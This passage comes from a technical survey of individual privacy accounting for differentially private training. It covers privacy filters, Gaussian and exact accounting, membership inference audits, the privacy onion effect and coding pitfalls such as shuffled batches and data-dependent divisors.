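| 1.0 | 96.25% | 96.25% | 94.45% | 95.33% |

With tuned settings, the filter raises accuracy by about a third of a percentage point at ε = 0.3, which is less than the reported deviation of almost half a point between runs. At ε = 1, accuracy had already levelled off by step k, so the filtered runs took no extra steps and the results with and without the filter are identical.

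When the threshold is too high, the filter adds 7.8 points at ε = 0.3 and reduces the deviation between runs from 3.95 points to 0.91.

The filter helps here because it largely offsets the effect of setting the threshold too high. Raising C by half multiplies the worst-case privacy loss of a step by 2.25, so ordinary training has to stop after fewer than half as many steps. But the higher threshold doesn't lengthen most gradients. The noise and the guarantee are unchanged, so S is too, and an example whose gradients are below the tuned threshold can be used in as many steps as before.

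In every row, though, the filtered run with the wrong threshold is less accurate than the ordinary run with the right one. Tuning the threshold therefore improves accuracy more than adding a filter does. The experiment may still understate what a filter can do, because Feldman and Zrnic tuned the settings for ordinary training and not for the filter.

### Why tuning removes most of the gain

Feldman and Zrnic attribute the small gain in the tuned runs to the tuning, which in effect selects a threshold at which the hard examples use up their budget by the planned end of training. The examples with budget left are mostly ones the model already classifies correctly. Their gradients are short, which leaves them with budget but also means that further steps on them change the model very little.

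Yu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this problem extends beyond one experiment. A filter could keep their typical MNIST image for many more steps, but the model had little left to learn from it. The model had more to learn from their typical CIFAR-10 image, but if the image's gradient norms stayed the same, its remaining budget would cover only about a third more steps.

Searching for the best threshold is usually impractical in federated learning, where the data stay on users' devices. When human analysts choose the queries, there may be no training settings to tune.

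Feldman and Zrnic analyse counting queries, which suit a filter much better than tuned training does. Suppose a platform counts how many users did a certain thing each day for 1,000 days, and most users did it on at most five of them. Worst-case accounting adds privacy loss for every user on all 1,000 days, whereas a filter adds it only on the days when that user is counted. The platform can therefore give the same guarantee with noise whose standard deviation is about 14 times smaller. The filter leaves out a user's activity after five counted days, so the counts stay accurate as long as few users exceed that limit.

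### Why the experiments use full batches

Exact individual accounting requires computing the gradient of every example at every step, including examples outside the batch. Feldman and Zrnic conclude that a step with a small batch therefore takes as much computation as one with the full dataset.

Full-batch training also needed fewer steps and gave better accuracy for the same ε in Feldman and Zrnic's experiments. Without a filter, it reached 94.62% at ε = 0.5. The published result in the Opacus library for small-batch training of the same network is 94.63%, but at ε = 1.16. The comparison is not quite even, because Feldman and Zrnic tuned their settings extensively, while the Opacus figure is the library's own published result. MNIST is also small enough to process in full at every step, which would take far more computation with a large model and dataset.

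### A tighter filter for Gaussian noise

For full-batch training, a filter can use the exact Gaussian calculation from the 100-step example instead of RDP. A procedure satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ if its outputs with and without an example are no easier to tell apart than two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means are μ apart. For one full-batch step, an example's parameter is ‖g‖/σ. Over several steps, the square of the total parameter is the sum of the squares for each step.

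The Gaussian filter therefore tracks the same sum of squared norms as the Rényi filter. It drops an example before the sum of its squared parameters exceeds μ₀², where μ₀ is the budget. The Gaussian filter differs only in the final conversion to ε, which lowers ε from 5.3 to 4.4 in the 100-step example.

An engineer can also keep ε fixed and train for longer. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* calculates that, with σ = 100C and a worst-case ε of 0.8, the number of steps can rise by 18%, from 420 to 495.

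In 2022, two groups independently proved that the budget also holds when each parameter depends on earlier outputs. The proof in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* resembles the gambler's argument. It shows that, on average, there is no rise in the δ that would result if the example spent its entire remaining budget in one Gaussian step.

*Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Smith and Thakurta, 2022) gives a proof by simulation. Let W be a single random number with variance 1, with mean μ₀ if the example was in the data and mean 0 if it wasn't. The paper constructs a program that receives only W and produces a sequence of noisy answers with the same distribution as the real ones. An attacker who sees the real answers therefore learns no more than one who sees W.

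Suppose the budget is μ₀ = 1 and the first two steps have parameters 0.6 and 0.8. The program draws a standard normal number V and produces the answers

0.6W + 0.8V and 0.8W − 0.6V.

The answers have means 0.6 and 0.8 if the example was in the data, and both means are 0 otherwise. In either case, the answers are independent and have variance 1, like the real ones.

The program can produce the first answer before the second parameter is chosen. If the analyst sees the first answer and then chooses 0.5 instead, the program produces 0.5W − 0.375V and adds enough fresh noise to bring the variance up to 1. This works for any choice as long as the squared parameters add up to no more than 1, so adaptive choices cause no extra privacy loss.

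### Unequal effects on hospital patients

*Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* tests the Gaussian filter on the MIMIC-III hospital records. The model, a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) trained with full batches, predicts which of 25 acute conditions a patient has. The filter had a negligible effect on overall performance when the settings were well tuned but helped when they were poorly chosen, as it did on MNIST.

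The paper also follows five groups of patients, each with 1,000 training records and 400 test records. One group has none of the 25 conditions. The other four are patients with pneumonia, patients without it, patients who had a heart attack and those who had not. The filter began to drop records after 50 epochs. From then on, training and test losses fell for the group that the model already predicted best and rose for other groups.

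This happens because records that the model predicts badly keep having large gradients, so they use up their budget first. Once they drop out, training continues on the remaining records, and the model can get worse on the patients it already predicted badly. Even without a filter, DP-SGD is known to reduce accuracy more for some groups than others, and here the filter widened the gap.

The filter made the average ε more equal across groups because the better-protected patients lost privacy as training continued on their records. Records that had already spent their budget gained no privacy from this, so the greater equality did not directly benefit anyone.

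A stopping rule based on overall accuracy could hide the problem. If most patients belong to groups that the model predicts well, their improvement can outweigh a smaller group's losses, and training will continue. An engineer using a filter would need to measure accuracy separately for each group and add noise to keep those measurements private too.

### Why the Gaussian filter suits only full batches

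Sampling batches at random does not lower the Gaussian parameter. Regehr, Hu and colleagues point out in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) that a sampled step with sensitivity 1 has the parameter 1/σ whatever the sampling rate. For an example with clipped gradient g, the parameter is ‖g‖/σ, the same as if the example were in every batch.

Random sampling does not lower this parameter, because the parameter has to cover even the rarest outputs. Far out in the direction of g, an output can be millions of times more likely if the example is in the batch than if it is not. Sampling multiplies this factor by roughly q, but the factor grows without limit, so far enough out it outweighs even a q of one in a million. These outputs hardly affect an ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee, which can count them as part of δ because they are so rare.

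The resulting bound is much looser at small sampling rates. In the earlier setting with q = 0.01, σ = C = 1 and 1,000 steps, RDP accounting gives an ε of about 2.5 for an example whose gradient norm is 1 throughout. The Gaussian parameter for the same run is √1,000, or about 32, which corresponds to an ε of more than 600.

*Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* tries to avoid this by fitting a Gaussian to the exact privacy curve of the whole run. On 1,000 random MNIST examples, trained with batches of 300 for 50 epochs, the fit gave smaller individual ε values than RDP. It can be close over the range of ε that matters in practice but, for the reason just given, it can't hold for the rarest outputs. The paper calls the method approximate, and the ε values it gives for random batches are not strict bounds.

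### Exact accounting can exceed its budget

An RDP value at one order, or a Gaussian parameter, summarises a step's privacy loss in a single number. Exact accounting keeps a whole curve, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. When the curves of all steps are fixed in advance, software can combine them efficiently with fast Fourier transforms. The obvious filter would combine the curves of the steps so far and allow the next step only if the total stays within a budget curve.

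Tran, Koskela and colleagues (*f-Differential Privacy Filters*, 2026) and Regehr and colleagues independently proved that this filter can exceed its budget. The failure arises when two possible continuations of a run have curves that cross, so that neither is worse than the other at every ε. For example, one might often reveal a little, while the other usually reveals nothing but occasionally reveals a lot.

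Suppose the budget allows either of two continuations after the first step. An analyst who commits to one in advance stays within the budget, but an analyst who sees the first output can pick whichever continuation will make that output more revealing. Choosing this way can reveal more than either fixed plan. The filter doesn't account for this because it checks only the path that the run actually takes.

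RDP totals at the same order don't have this problem because they are single numbers. Any two can be ranked, so there is a clear worst case to compare with the budget.

The problem affects individual accounting even if nobody is trying to exploit it, because the current model determines an example's next gradient norm. A larger norm is always at least as revealing in one sampled step with a given q and σ, but there may be no such ranking for sequences of several steps. Tran and colleagues give an example with q = 0.5 in which the first gradient has norm 1.3σ. The next two gradients either both have norm 2σ, or have norms 0.1σ and 10σ. Choosing between these two continuations based on the first output exceeds a privacy budget that each would stay within if it were fixed in advance.

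The counterexample uses gradient norms, a switching rule and a budget chosen to produce a failure. A gradient of norm 10σ would require a clipping threshold at least ten times the noise level, which no sensible private training run would use. The example disproves the general guarantee, but it doesn't show that ordinary DP-SGD runs exceed their budgets by a noticeable amount.

Regehr and colleagues also show that, apart from some unrealistic special cases, the exact filter respects every possible budget only if all combinations of the allowed steps can be ranked from least to most revealing. Combinations of full-batch Gaussian steps can be ranked this way because each is equivalent to a single Gaussian step, but combinations of sampled Gaussian steps cannot. Tran and colleagues prove a similar result under stronger assumptions, which they revised after Regehr found a gap in an earlier version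 of their proof.

### How large the excess can be

Regehr and colleagues bound how far the exact filter can exceed a budget stated as a single pair (ε, δ). After at most k steps, the filter still satisfies differential privacy with ε replaced by χ(ε+1) and δ by χδ. If ε is not very small, χ grows no faster than log k · log(1/δ).

This bound is reassuring in theory but too loose to use in practice. For 1,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the product of the two logarithms is about 80, and the bound also contains an unoptimised constant. A nominal ε of 2 could become a proven ε in the hundreds. Regehr and colleagues don't know whether a factor of this kind is necessary, so the true increase may be much smaller.

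The result also assumes that each step is symmetric, meaning that adding an example and removing it are equally hard to detect. A sampled Gaussian step isn't symmetric, so an accountant would first have to replace the step's curve with a more pessimistic, symmetric one.

### Attempts to recover the lost accuracy

Regehr and colleagues propose a valid filter that wastes less of a Gaussian budget. The ordinary Gaussian filter converts each step into a Gaussian parameter and subtracts its square from the budget. The new filter finds the largest Gaussian budget that, combined with the step's exact privacy curve, still fits within the budget available before the step. It carries this remainder, called the residue, forward to the next step.

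For small steps that satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, the residue filter allows about 57% more steps on average when the budget is large, which is asymptotically as many as if the analyst had fixed all the steps in advance. There is no such gain for sampled Gaussian steps, because their rarest outputs constrain the residue in the same way as they constrain the Gaussian parameter. Both filters therefore deduct ‖g‖²/σ² per step.

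Tran and colleagues take a different approach, based on the central limit theorem. The privacy loss of a long run is the sum of many small random losses, so its distribution is often close to a bell curve. When q is small, their filter charges an example approximately

½q²(exp(‖g‖²/σ²) − 1)

per step. If the total charge stays below B, the run behaves approximately like a single Gaussian step with parameter √(2B). An individual version of the algorithm keeps a separate total for each example and shortens its gradient when little budget remains. Unlike the exact Gaussian parameter, this charge does fall with the sampling rate.

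In the setting with q = 0.01, σ = C = 1 and 1,000 steps, this approximation gives an ε of about 1.6 for an example at the threshold, compared with 2.5 from RDP. The two differ partly because RDP is loose, but the approximation may also underestimate the true privacy loss.

Tran and colleagues tested the approximation by simulating ten billion runs for each sampling rate q and each direction of the privacy comparison. At q = 0.1, the filter clearly underestimated the privacy loss, and the largest gap between the simulated distribution and the bell curve was about 0.0145. The gap fell to 0.0035 at q = 0.01, in line with their theorem that the error vanishes as q approaches zero.

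An error of 0.0035 is still 350 times the usual δ of 10⁻⁵. Because the general theorem allows an error of this kind in the attacker's success rates, it can't support a guarantee with such a small δ. The simulations also used only one plausible rule for adapting the noise and the clipping threshold, which may not be the worst one.

### What remains for DP-SGD with small batches

The Rényi filter remains valid for small batches, because Theorem 3.1 applies to any kind of step. The program adds up each example's individual RDP values, computed with the formula for random batches, and drops the example before its total exceeds the budget. It has to fix the order α in advance or enforce a separate budget at each of several orders.

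The leftover privacy budget can be large. In the same setting, RDP order 8 gives the best worst-case ε. At that order, a budget that lasts 1,000 steps for an example with gradient norm 1 would last nearly 55,000 steps for one with norm 0.2. The filter also keeps the benefit of sampling, but converting RDP to ε adds slack.

The main obstacle is still having to compute every example's gradient at every step. Measuring the gradient norms only occasionally and clipping each gradient to its last recorded norm, as Yu and colleagues do, could reduce this computation. The accuracy experiments in the papers on filters all use full batches, so they don't show whether the extra training would justify the computation these measurements require.

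## Evidence from privacy attacks

Individual accounting gives an upper bound on how much a training run can reveal about an example, while a privacy attack can give a lower bound. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model guesses whether a particular example was in its training set. If the guesses are right more often than a claimed ε allows, the claim is false. If they are right only half the time, that could mean either that the model reveals little or that the attack is weak.

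### Turning guesses into a lower bound

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr and colleagues train models many times with and without an example and record how often the attacker guesses "used". The earlier limit on correct guesses, solved for ε, then gives

ε ≥ log((correct "used" rate − δ) / false "used" rate).

They apply the same formula to "not used" guesses and keep the larger result.

Their weakest attacker sees only the final model's outputs and must guess whether an ordinary example, drawn at random, was used in training. On CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of 4, this attacker guessed "used" for 1.7% of the examples that were used and 0.2% of those that were not. Those rates alone give a lower bound on ε of about 2.1, but allowing for chance in 1,000 trials reduces it to 0.31. Much of the gap between 0.31 and 4 therefore comes from the limited number of trials. Even an attacker who was never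 wrong in 1,000 trials could establish a lower bound of only 5.60.

The protocol draws the example at random, so the result combines many examples. It proves that at least one of them has an ε of 0.31 or more, but does not show which one.

### Attacking groups with different average ε

Yu and colleagues tested whether groups with a higher average ε are easier to attack. Their attacker guesses that an image was used in training if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. For each group, they took equal numbers of training and test images, chose the best threshold on half of them, and measured the attack's success rate on the other half.

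On models trained with DP-SGD, the attack's success rate was close to 50% for every group, so the results can't confirm or contradict the ordering by ε. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks exist. On CIFAR-10 models trained without differential privacy, the attacker was right most often about cat images (79.7%) and least often about ship images (61.4%). Cats also had the highest average ε under DP-SGD, and ships the lowest.

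This agreement has a simpler explanation. Suppose a model classifies all its training images of a class correctly but only 80% of new ones. An attacker who guesses "used" whenever the model is right will succeed 60% of the time. If the model classifies only 60% of new images correctly, the attacker succeeds 70% of the time. Classes that are harder to learn are therefore easier to attack this way, and Yu and colleagues had already found that these classes tend to have a higher ε. The result supports using ε as a rough ranking of groups, but it doesn't test whether an average of about 7.3 for cats is close to the true leakage of the private model.

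### What models trained without privacy can show

Ordinary training can memorise a mislabelled image, and an attacker can then use its low final loss to infer that it was in the training set. Under DP-SGD the image's loss stays high, so an attacker would have to look for evidence in the noisy updates instead. The image can still rank as highly exposed under both training methods.

The loss threshold is also a poor attack on models trained without differential privacy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested it on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it ranks as most likely to be training examples. Some images are so easy that their loss is low whether or not the model trained on them.

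The likelihood ratio attack corrects for this by training extra models with and without each example. The attacker then checks which group better matches the target model's loss on that example. When the attack was allowed to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the images not used in training, it identified 8.4% of the training images, while the simple threshold identified none.

Carlini and colleagues also added 1,000 unusual images at a time to CIFAR-10. Mislabelled images were much easier to identify as training data than ordinary ones, and correctly labelled images from a slightly different source fell in between. This is better evidence than the comparison of cats and ships because the attack accounts for each example's difficulty, but it still comes from models trained without differential privacy. They report preliminary evidence that even a differential privacy guarantee too weak to be meaningful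 might stop their attack at low false-positive rates, so differences of this size may not carry over to DP-SGD.

### Attacks that reach the worst-case bound

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker more power in stages. In the intermediate stages, the attacker could design the inserted example, see every intermediate model, change the example during training, or insert a gradient directly. The last stage used the malicious dataset that yielded a lower bound on ε of 3.6, against a proven ε of 4. On a dataset of shopping records with a proven ε of 2, changing the example during training raised the lower bound from 0.25 to 0.37. Access to the intermediate models helped only slightly when the attacker had to use a fixed example.

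Later audits needed less powerful attackers. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reviews audits that came within about 30% of the proven ε, including some in which the attacker saw only the final model. In one of these, the attacker inserted an image instead of a gradient. Hiding the intermediate models therefore doesn't guarantee much lower leakage for every possible example.

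These audits are meant to find a procedure's maximum leakage, and Wang and colleagues point out that this is easier with small datasets. One earlier audit compared a single record with an empty dataset, and another started from two records. With so few other examples, the added noise is almost the only thing hiding the target record.

These attacks are consistent with individual accounting, because an inserted gradient of norm C has an individual ε equal to the worst case. The malicious-dataset attack suggests that individual ε values below the worst case can also be tight. In that attack, all other gradients are zero and the model never changes, so halving the inserted gradient affects the attack exactly as doubling the noise would. If the attack is nearly optimal at both noise levels, it will also come close to the individual ε of the shorter gradient. Tightness is harder to judge for real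 examples, because their gradients change with the model.

### Why ordinary examples are harder to attack

*Gradients Look Alike* starts from an observation by Nicholas Carlini and others that strong attacks on CIFAR-10 are far less successful against many examples than DP-SGD's guarantee would allow. If an example has a small per-instance ε, no attack could do well against it, so the poor results can't be explained only by weak attacks.

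How much of the gap this explains depends on the dataset. In the single-run measurements on MNIST, the median individual ε was low enough to explain much of an attack's failure. Nasr and colleagues' weakest attacker also did no better than chance on MNIST, though with different training settings. On CIFAR-10, the median individual ε was so close to the worst case that it explains almost nothing about an attack that succeeds half the time.

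Part of the remaining gap comes from treating ε as a limit on an attack's average accuracy. In the earlier 100-step example, the worst-case ε of 4.4 alone would allow 99% accuracy, but the best possible attack reaches 69%. With δ at 10⁻⁵, ε mostly describes rare outputs that reveal much more than usual.

In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) directly bound the attacker's advantage over guessing, without this conversion. Their method approximates the noisy gradients of a run with a single Gaussian. For membership inference, the resulting bound matches the best existing ones and takes orders of magnitude less time to compute.

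Cherubin and colleagues' membership bound covers the two records that are easiest to tell apart, rather than each individual record, and it assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model. They tried to find a tighter bound for attackers who see only the final model but did not succeed.

Their bound for attribute inference does depend on the data. In this attack, the attacker knows most of a record and wants to infer a missing value, such as the person's race. The bound depends on the distance between the gradients that the possible values would produce. Two gradients can both reach the clipping threshold and still be close together, so a record with the maximum individual ε may be well protected against this attack.

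### Removing the most exposed examples exposes others

If a few outliers account for most successful attacks, removing them should make the rest of the dataset look much safer. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using CIFAR-10 models trained without differential privacy. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the dataset and used the likelihood ratio attack to measure each image's exposure. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment.

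| Images attacked | Training images identified at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed, before removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after removal and retraining | 0.6% |

The remaining images became about six times as easy to identify as before. Measurement noise can't explain this, since 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same across two independent sets of 100,000 models. The smaller dataset can't explain it either, because removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect. Replacing the removed images with 5,000 randomly labelled images from another dataset didn't restore the protection.

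The effect was local. Carlini and colleagues picked ten images that had become much more exposed and, for each one, removed only the 25 images that most influenced its exposure. This raised the attacker's average advantage by 0.22, compared with 0.38 when all 5,000 were removed. Even images that were almost perfectly safe at first could become vulnerable. For ten of them, removing 25 chosen images raised the average advantage from 0.02 to 0.14.

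An individual ε can go out of date in the same way, because it applies only to the training run it was calculated for. If the model is retrained without the similar images that helped it learn an example, that example's gradient may stay large. A CIFAR-10 image with an ε of 1.0 in the original run could then have any value up to the worst-case 7.8 in the new one.

Differential privacy limits how much removing any one example can affect the trained model, but this guarantee weakens quickly as more examples are removed. If each example has an ε of 1, removing 25 could change the probability of a given outcome by a factor of up to e²⁵, or about 70 billion. Yu and colleagues warn that deletion requests could therefore weaken protection for the people whose data remains, especially if groups with a high ε ask for deletion more often.

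The onion experiments don't show how large the effect is under DP-SGD. Modi and colleagues looked for it in a version of DP-SGD that filters out outliers during training. The filter did not expose other examples nearly as often as ordinary DP-SGD exposes an inserted outlier.

### Estimating leakage for each example

The most direct test of individual accounting would compare each example's upper bound on privacy loss with a lower bound from attacks on that example. This comparison is hardest for the well-protected examples that make individual accounting interesting.

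The example with gradient norm 0.2 in the 100-step run has an exact ε of 0.73. If the best possible attacker saw 1,000 runs with this example and 1,000 without it, counting right and wrong guesses would typically establish a lower bound on ε of only about 0.04. With 100,000 runs of each kind, the bound would rise to about 0.41. An audit could therefore show almost no leakage for this example even though its upper bound is exact.

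Fitting a distribution to the attacker's scores uses the data better. If the scores follow two bell curves of known width, 1,000 runs of each kind are enough to estimate the distance between the curves and establish a lower bound of about 0.39. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) applies a similar idea to audits that need only one training run. These audits insert many artificial examples, called canaries, and test how well an attacker can tell which ones the run used. The method gave tighter lower bounds for DP-SGD with 100 canaries than earlier methods did with nearly 2,500.

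That efficiency comes from pooling the canaries, so the result applies to the training procedure as a whole, not to individual examples. Pooling could test individual accounting if the researcher grouped real examples by their individual ε. If every member of a group has an ε below 0.5, an attack on that group should never establish a value above 0.5, apart from statistical error. The 200,000-model design of the onion experiments could produce a separate estimate for every example, though training that many models with DP-SGD would take a lot of compute.

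The lower bounds found by audits can also change while the proven ε stays the same. Modi and colleagues' filter scores each example using the privately trained model and drops outliers. With the filter, their audits found an ε close to zero, with the same proven bound as ordinary DP-SGD and almost no loss of accuracy. They conclude that either the true leakage is lower than the theory predicts or the audits miss some of it. Individual accounting may partly explain this, because a canary adds nothing further to its own privacy loss once it stops entering the updates. The proven bound must also cover any outlier that the filter fails to drop.

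Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lowering an individual bound makes attacks less successful in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. They trained synthetic data generators from noisy summary statistics, not with DP-SGD, and gave unusual records less weight. A smaller weight lowers a record's bound for the same reason that a shorter gradient does. On simulated data with ε = 4, the attacker's advantage on the most unusual tenth of records fell from 0.760 to 0.728. Assigning the same weights at random reduced the advantage less.

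On real data, weighting had a modest benefit for breast cancer records and an inconsistent one for census and credit records. Asiaee and colleagues suggest that weighting helps only when the attacker relies on the statistics that the weighting controls. Their attacks measure how close a record lies to the artificial data, and they caution that a more sophisticated attacker might do better.

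## Conditions on the training code and on the use of individual values

An individual ε is valid only if the training code satisfies the proof's assumptions. The one-step formula assumes that the rest of the batch reveals nothing about whether an example was included, and that the example affects the update only through its own clipped gradient. Common programming choices violate one or the other of these assumptions, and the resulting error can be worst for the examples that seem best protected.

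### Shuffled batches

The proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently. Most programs instead shuffle the data into batches of equal size but still report ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Yu and colleagues, who use Poisson sampling themselves, call the resulting discrepancy mild.

Shuffling the data can give much weaker privacy than Poisson sampling. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) considers one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.4C. At ε = 4, Poisson sampling gives a δ of at most 0.0000118, while shuffling gives at least 0.226, about 19,000 times as much. Data in a fixed order gives 0.244, so shuffling adds almost no privacy here. Even at ε = 12, shuffling gives a δ of at least 0.000075, which is still higher than Poisson sampling gives at ε = 4.

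With shuffling, the other examples can reveal which batch contains the target. Suppose the clipping norm C is 1, the model has one parameter, the target's gradient is +1 and every other gradient is −1. Every batch has exactly b examples, so a batch without the target sums to −b. The target's batch sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if a blank record replaces the target. In either case, an attacker can tell which step to examine if there is little noise. Under Poisson sampling, the other examples in a batch carry no information about whether the target is in it.

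A small gradient doesn't prevent this. If the target's gradient is only 0.2, its batch sums to −b + 1.2 and still stands out, because the target takes the place of an example whose gradient is −1.

An accountant can still give a safe value for shuffled training by assuming that the random order provides no privacy benefit. Each example enters one batch per pass, so it incurs the privacy loss of one full-batch step per pass. In the earlier setting with σ = C = 1, 1,000 steps at q = 0.01 amount to ten passes. For norms fixed in advance, the RDP bound rises from about 2.5 under Poisson sampling to 20 for an example with gradient norm 1, and from about 0.31 to 3.2 for one with norm 0.2. The true values for shuffled training may be lower, but the Poisson figures don't show that.

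Poisson sampling is inconvenient because batch sizes vary, while some hardware and software need a fixed size. Chua and colleagues propose dropping random examples from any batch above a cap and filling smaller batches up to the cap with dummy examples of zero weight. This adds at most T(1 + e^ε)Ψ to δ, where T is the number of steps and Ψ is the probability that a batch exceeds the cap. For the main CIFAR-10 run described earlier, with an average batch of 4,096, a cap of 4,650 would add less than 10⁻¹⁰ to δ.

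Their other proposal, Balls-and-Bins sampling, puts each example into one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of the other examples. It is almost as easy to program as shuffling, and its worst-case guarantee was similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling in the settings they tested. It fits individual accounting less well because an example that enters one batch cannot enter another in the same pass. The steps are therefore not independent, and an accountant cannot simply add up a privacy loss for each step.

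Correct sampling does not remove the need for substantial noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, study one shuffled pass of M steps and show that some attack on a worst-case example must succeed often if σ is below C/√(2 ln M). For 10,000 steps the threshold is 0.23C, and below it an attacker who starts at even odds can tell whether the example was used in training at least 73% of the time. Poisson sampling has the same limit up to a constant factor. But the result is for a gradient of norm C, and rescaling the argument for a gradient a fifth as long lowers the threshold to a fifth, so ordinary examples could still be much safer.

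### What the code divides by

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size. If that number is a constant chosen before training, the division doesn't affect privacy, because anyone can undo it. Wang and colleagues examine three divisors that are not constant. In the table, N is the number of training examples.

| Divisor | What changes when someone adds an example |
|---|---|
| Actual batch size | The divisor grows by 1 in every batch the example enters |
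| N times q | The divisor grows slightly at every step, even when the example is not in the batch |
| N times q, rounded down | Usually nothing, but the divisor occasionally jumps by 1 |

In each case the division also rescales the noise, and an attacker can estimate its width from the model's many parameters.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem with the second divisor for a model with 1.5 million parameters, about the size of the largest models that Wang and colleagues analyse, trained on 60,000 images. Adding an image changes the noise width by one part in 60,000. At each step, an attacker who knows which other images are in the batch gets about as much evidence from all the parameters together as from two bell curves √(2 × 1,500,000)/60,000, or 0.029, standard deviations apart. Over 1,000 steps the distance grows to 0.91, which corresponds to an ε of about 3.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

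That calculation does not use the example's gradient. If an image's gradient were zero throughout training, the usual formula would give it an individual ε of zero, but its actual ε would be about 3.9. An error that barely matters compared with a worst-case ε of 8 can therefore make the low individual values meaningless.

Rounding the divisor down makes the effect rarer but larger. With q = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the divisor is 500. Removing one example gives 499.99, which rounds down to 499, so the noise width changes by one part in 500 instead of one in 50,000. With 50,050 examples, the divisor is 500 with or without the example, so nothing leaks through it.

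Dividing by the actual batch size causes another problem if the program adds noise of fixed width after averaging. *Gradients Look Alike* points out that a batch might contain only one or two examples, so the largest possible effect of one example rises from C/L to C, where L is the expected batch size. With L = 128, the same worst-case guarantee needs 128 times as much noise.

Wang and colleagues tested one training step of four published methods on neighbouring datasets of four and five images, with 10,000 trials per result. All four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. Their attack takes too much computation for large datasets, so they compare formulas for the full MNIST training set. The guarantee was noticeably weaker than claimed for the three methods that divide by N times q, and close to the claim for the one that divides by the actual batch size. With random batches, these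 formulas give only the protection they can prove, and the methods may protect more than that. An earlier audit that they cite found that the Opacus library leaked about 2.5 on small datasets against a reported ε of 1.2, and found no such gap on large ones.

According to a code review, Opacus version 0.13.0 divided the summed gradients by the actual batch size, and recent releases divide by N times q rounded down. Both divisors can change when someone adds or removes an example. An engineer can avoid this by dividing by a fixed constant instead.

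### A clipping threshold chosen from the data

On MNIST and UTKFace, Yu and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from setting C to the median initial gradient norm. Every example helps determine the median, so removing one changes C and therefore how much the program clips the other examples' gradients. Since σ is normally a multiple of C, the width of the noise changes too.

Removing one example from a typical dataset barely changes the median norm, but no useful bound on the change holds for all datasets. If half the norms are near 1 and half are near 10, removing one example can move the median from near 1 to near 10, which makes the noise about ten times as wide.

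The remedy is to add noise to the median and count its privacy loss. In the gender task, ε = 0.1 was enough for an accurate median. Simple addition then raises every example's ε by 0.1, which adds 2% to the highest individual value, 4.5, and doubles the lowest, 0.1. An engineer who wants to keep very low values can instead choose C without looking at the data, as Yu and colleagues did for CIFAR-10 by taking C = 1 from earlier work.

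### Telling people their own values

An individual ε comes from a private record, so it can reveal what the record contains, as in the case of the normal scan. It can also reveal other people's data, as in the earlier example from *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*. There the hidden quantity is a count Q, released with Gaussian noise as the number o. An attacker who knows that their own record is absent, and who learns their privacy loss at that output, L, can solve for the count:

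Q = o − 0.5 ± σ²L.

Only one of the two candidates is a whole number. If σ = 1, o = 0.1 and L = 0.4, the candidates are 0 and −0.8, so the attacker knows that the true count is 0. The leak occurs because the privacy loss depends directly on the count that the noise was meant to hide.

A person's ε for one DP-SGD trajectory reveals nothing about other people's records beyond what the trajectory itself reveals, if the program calculates it only from the intermediate models and that person's record. Suppose Ana and Ben are both in the training set. Ana's record affects Ben's ε only through the models. Anyone who has the trajectory and Ben's record can calculate Ben's ε without Ana's data, so telling Ben his ε reveals nothing further about Ana.

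Yu and colleagues prove a version of this in their Theorem 3.2, which shows that Ana's output-specific bound still holds if Ben receives his own ε together with the trajectory. He must receive the trajectory too because Ana's bound covers only a particular set of trajectories. If Ben received only his ε of 0.5, that value could have come from a trajectory in the set or from one outside it in which Ana's gradients were much larger. Including the trajectory removes this ambiguity by making the output a one-to-one function of the trajectory.

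Most people would receive only the final model and their own ε, and the theorem does not cover that case. Ana still has the ordinary worst-case guarantee for the run, which holds after any processing of the trajectory. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, she can rely on the worst-case ε of 7.8 whatever the program reports to Ben, but she cannot rely on a lower individual value.

Values averaged over repeated training runs need more care because they depend on extra models, trained on everyone's data, that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If the program averages over ten extra runs of the earlier 100-step example, ordinary accounting has to cover eleven runs, and the worst-case ε rises from 5.3 to about 21. One number per person probably reveals much less than ten whole models, but this general guarantee does not reflect this difference.

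### Publishing values for everyone

A company may want to publish how individual ε varies across its users without exposing any of them. For a fixed training trajectory, removing one example removes its value from the list and leaves the others unchanged. On MNIST, there are 60,000 values and none exceeds 2.4, so one example can shift the average by only about 0.00004, which a little noise is enough to hide.

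Yu and colleagues released the average and five quantiles of the individual values under differential privacy, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. On MNIST, this changed the average from 0.686 to 0.681, the median from 0.431 to 0.436 and the 90% quantile from 1.682 to 1.647. The mean error was 1.13% on MNIST and 0.91% on CIFAR-10.

The noise on a group's average is larger when the group is small. For a group of 2,000 people with values up to 4.5, the standard formula gives noise of about 0.11 on the average at ε = 0.1, which could hide a modest difference between groups.

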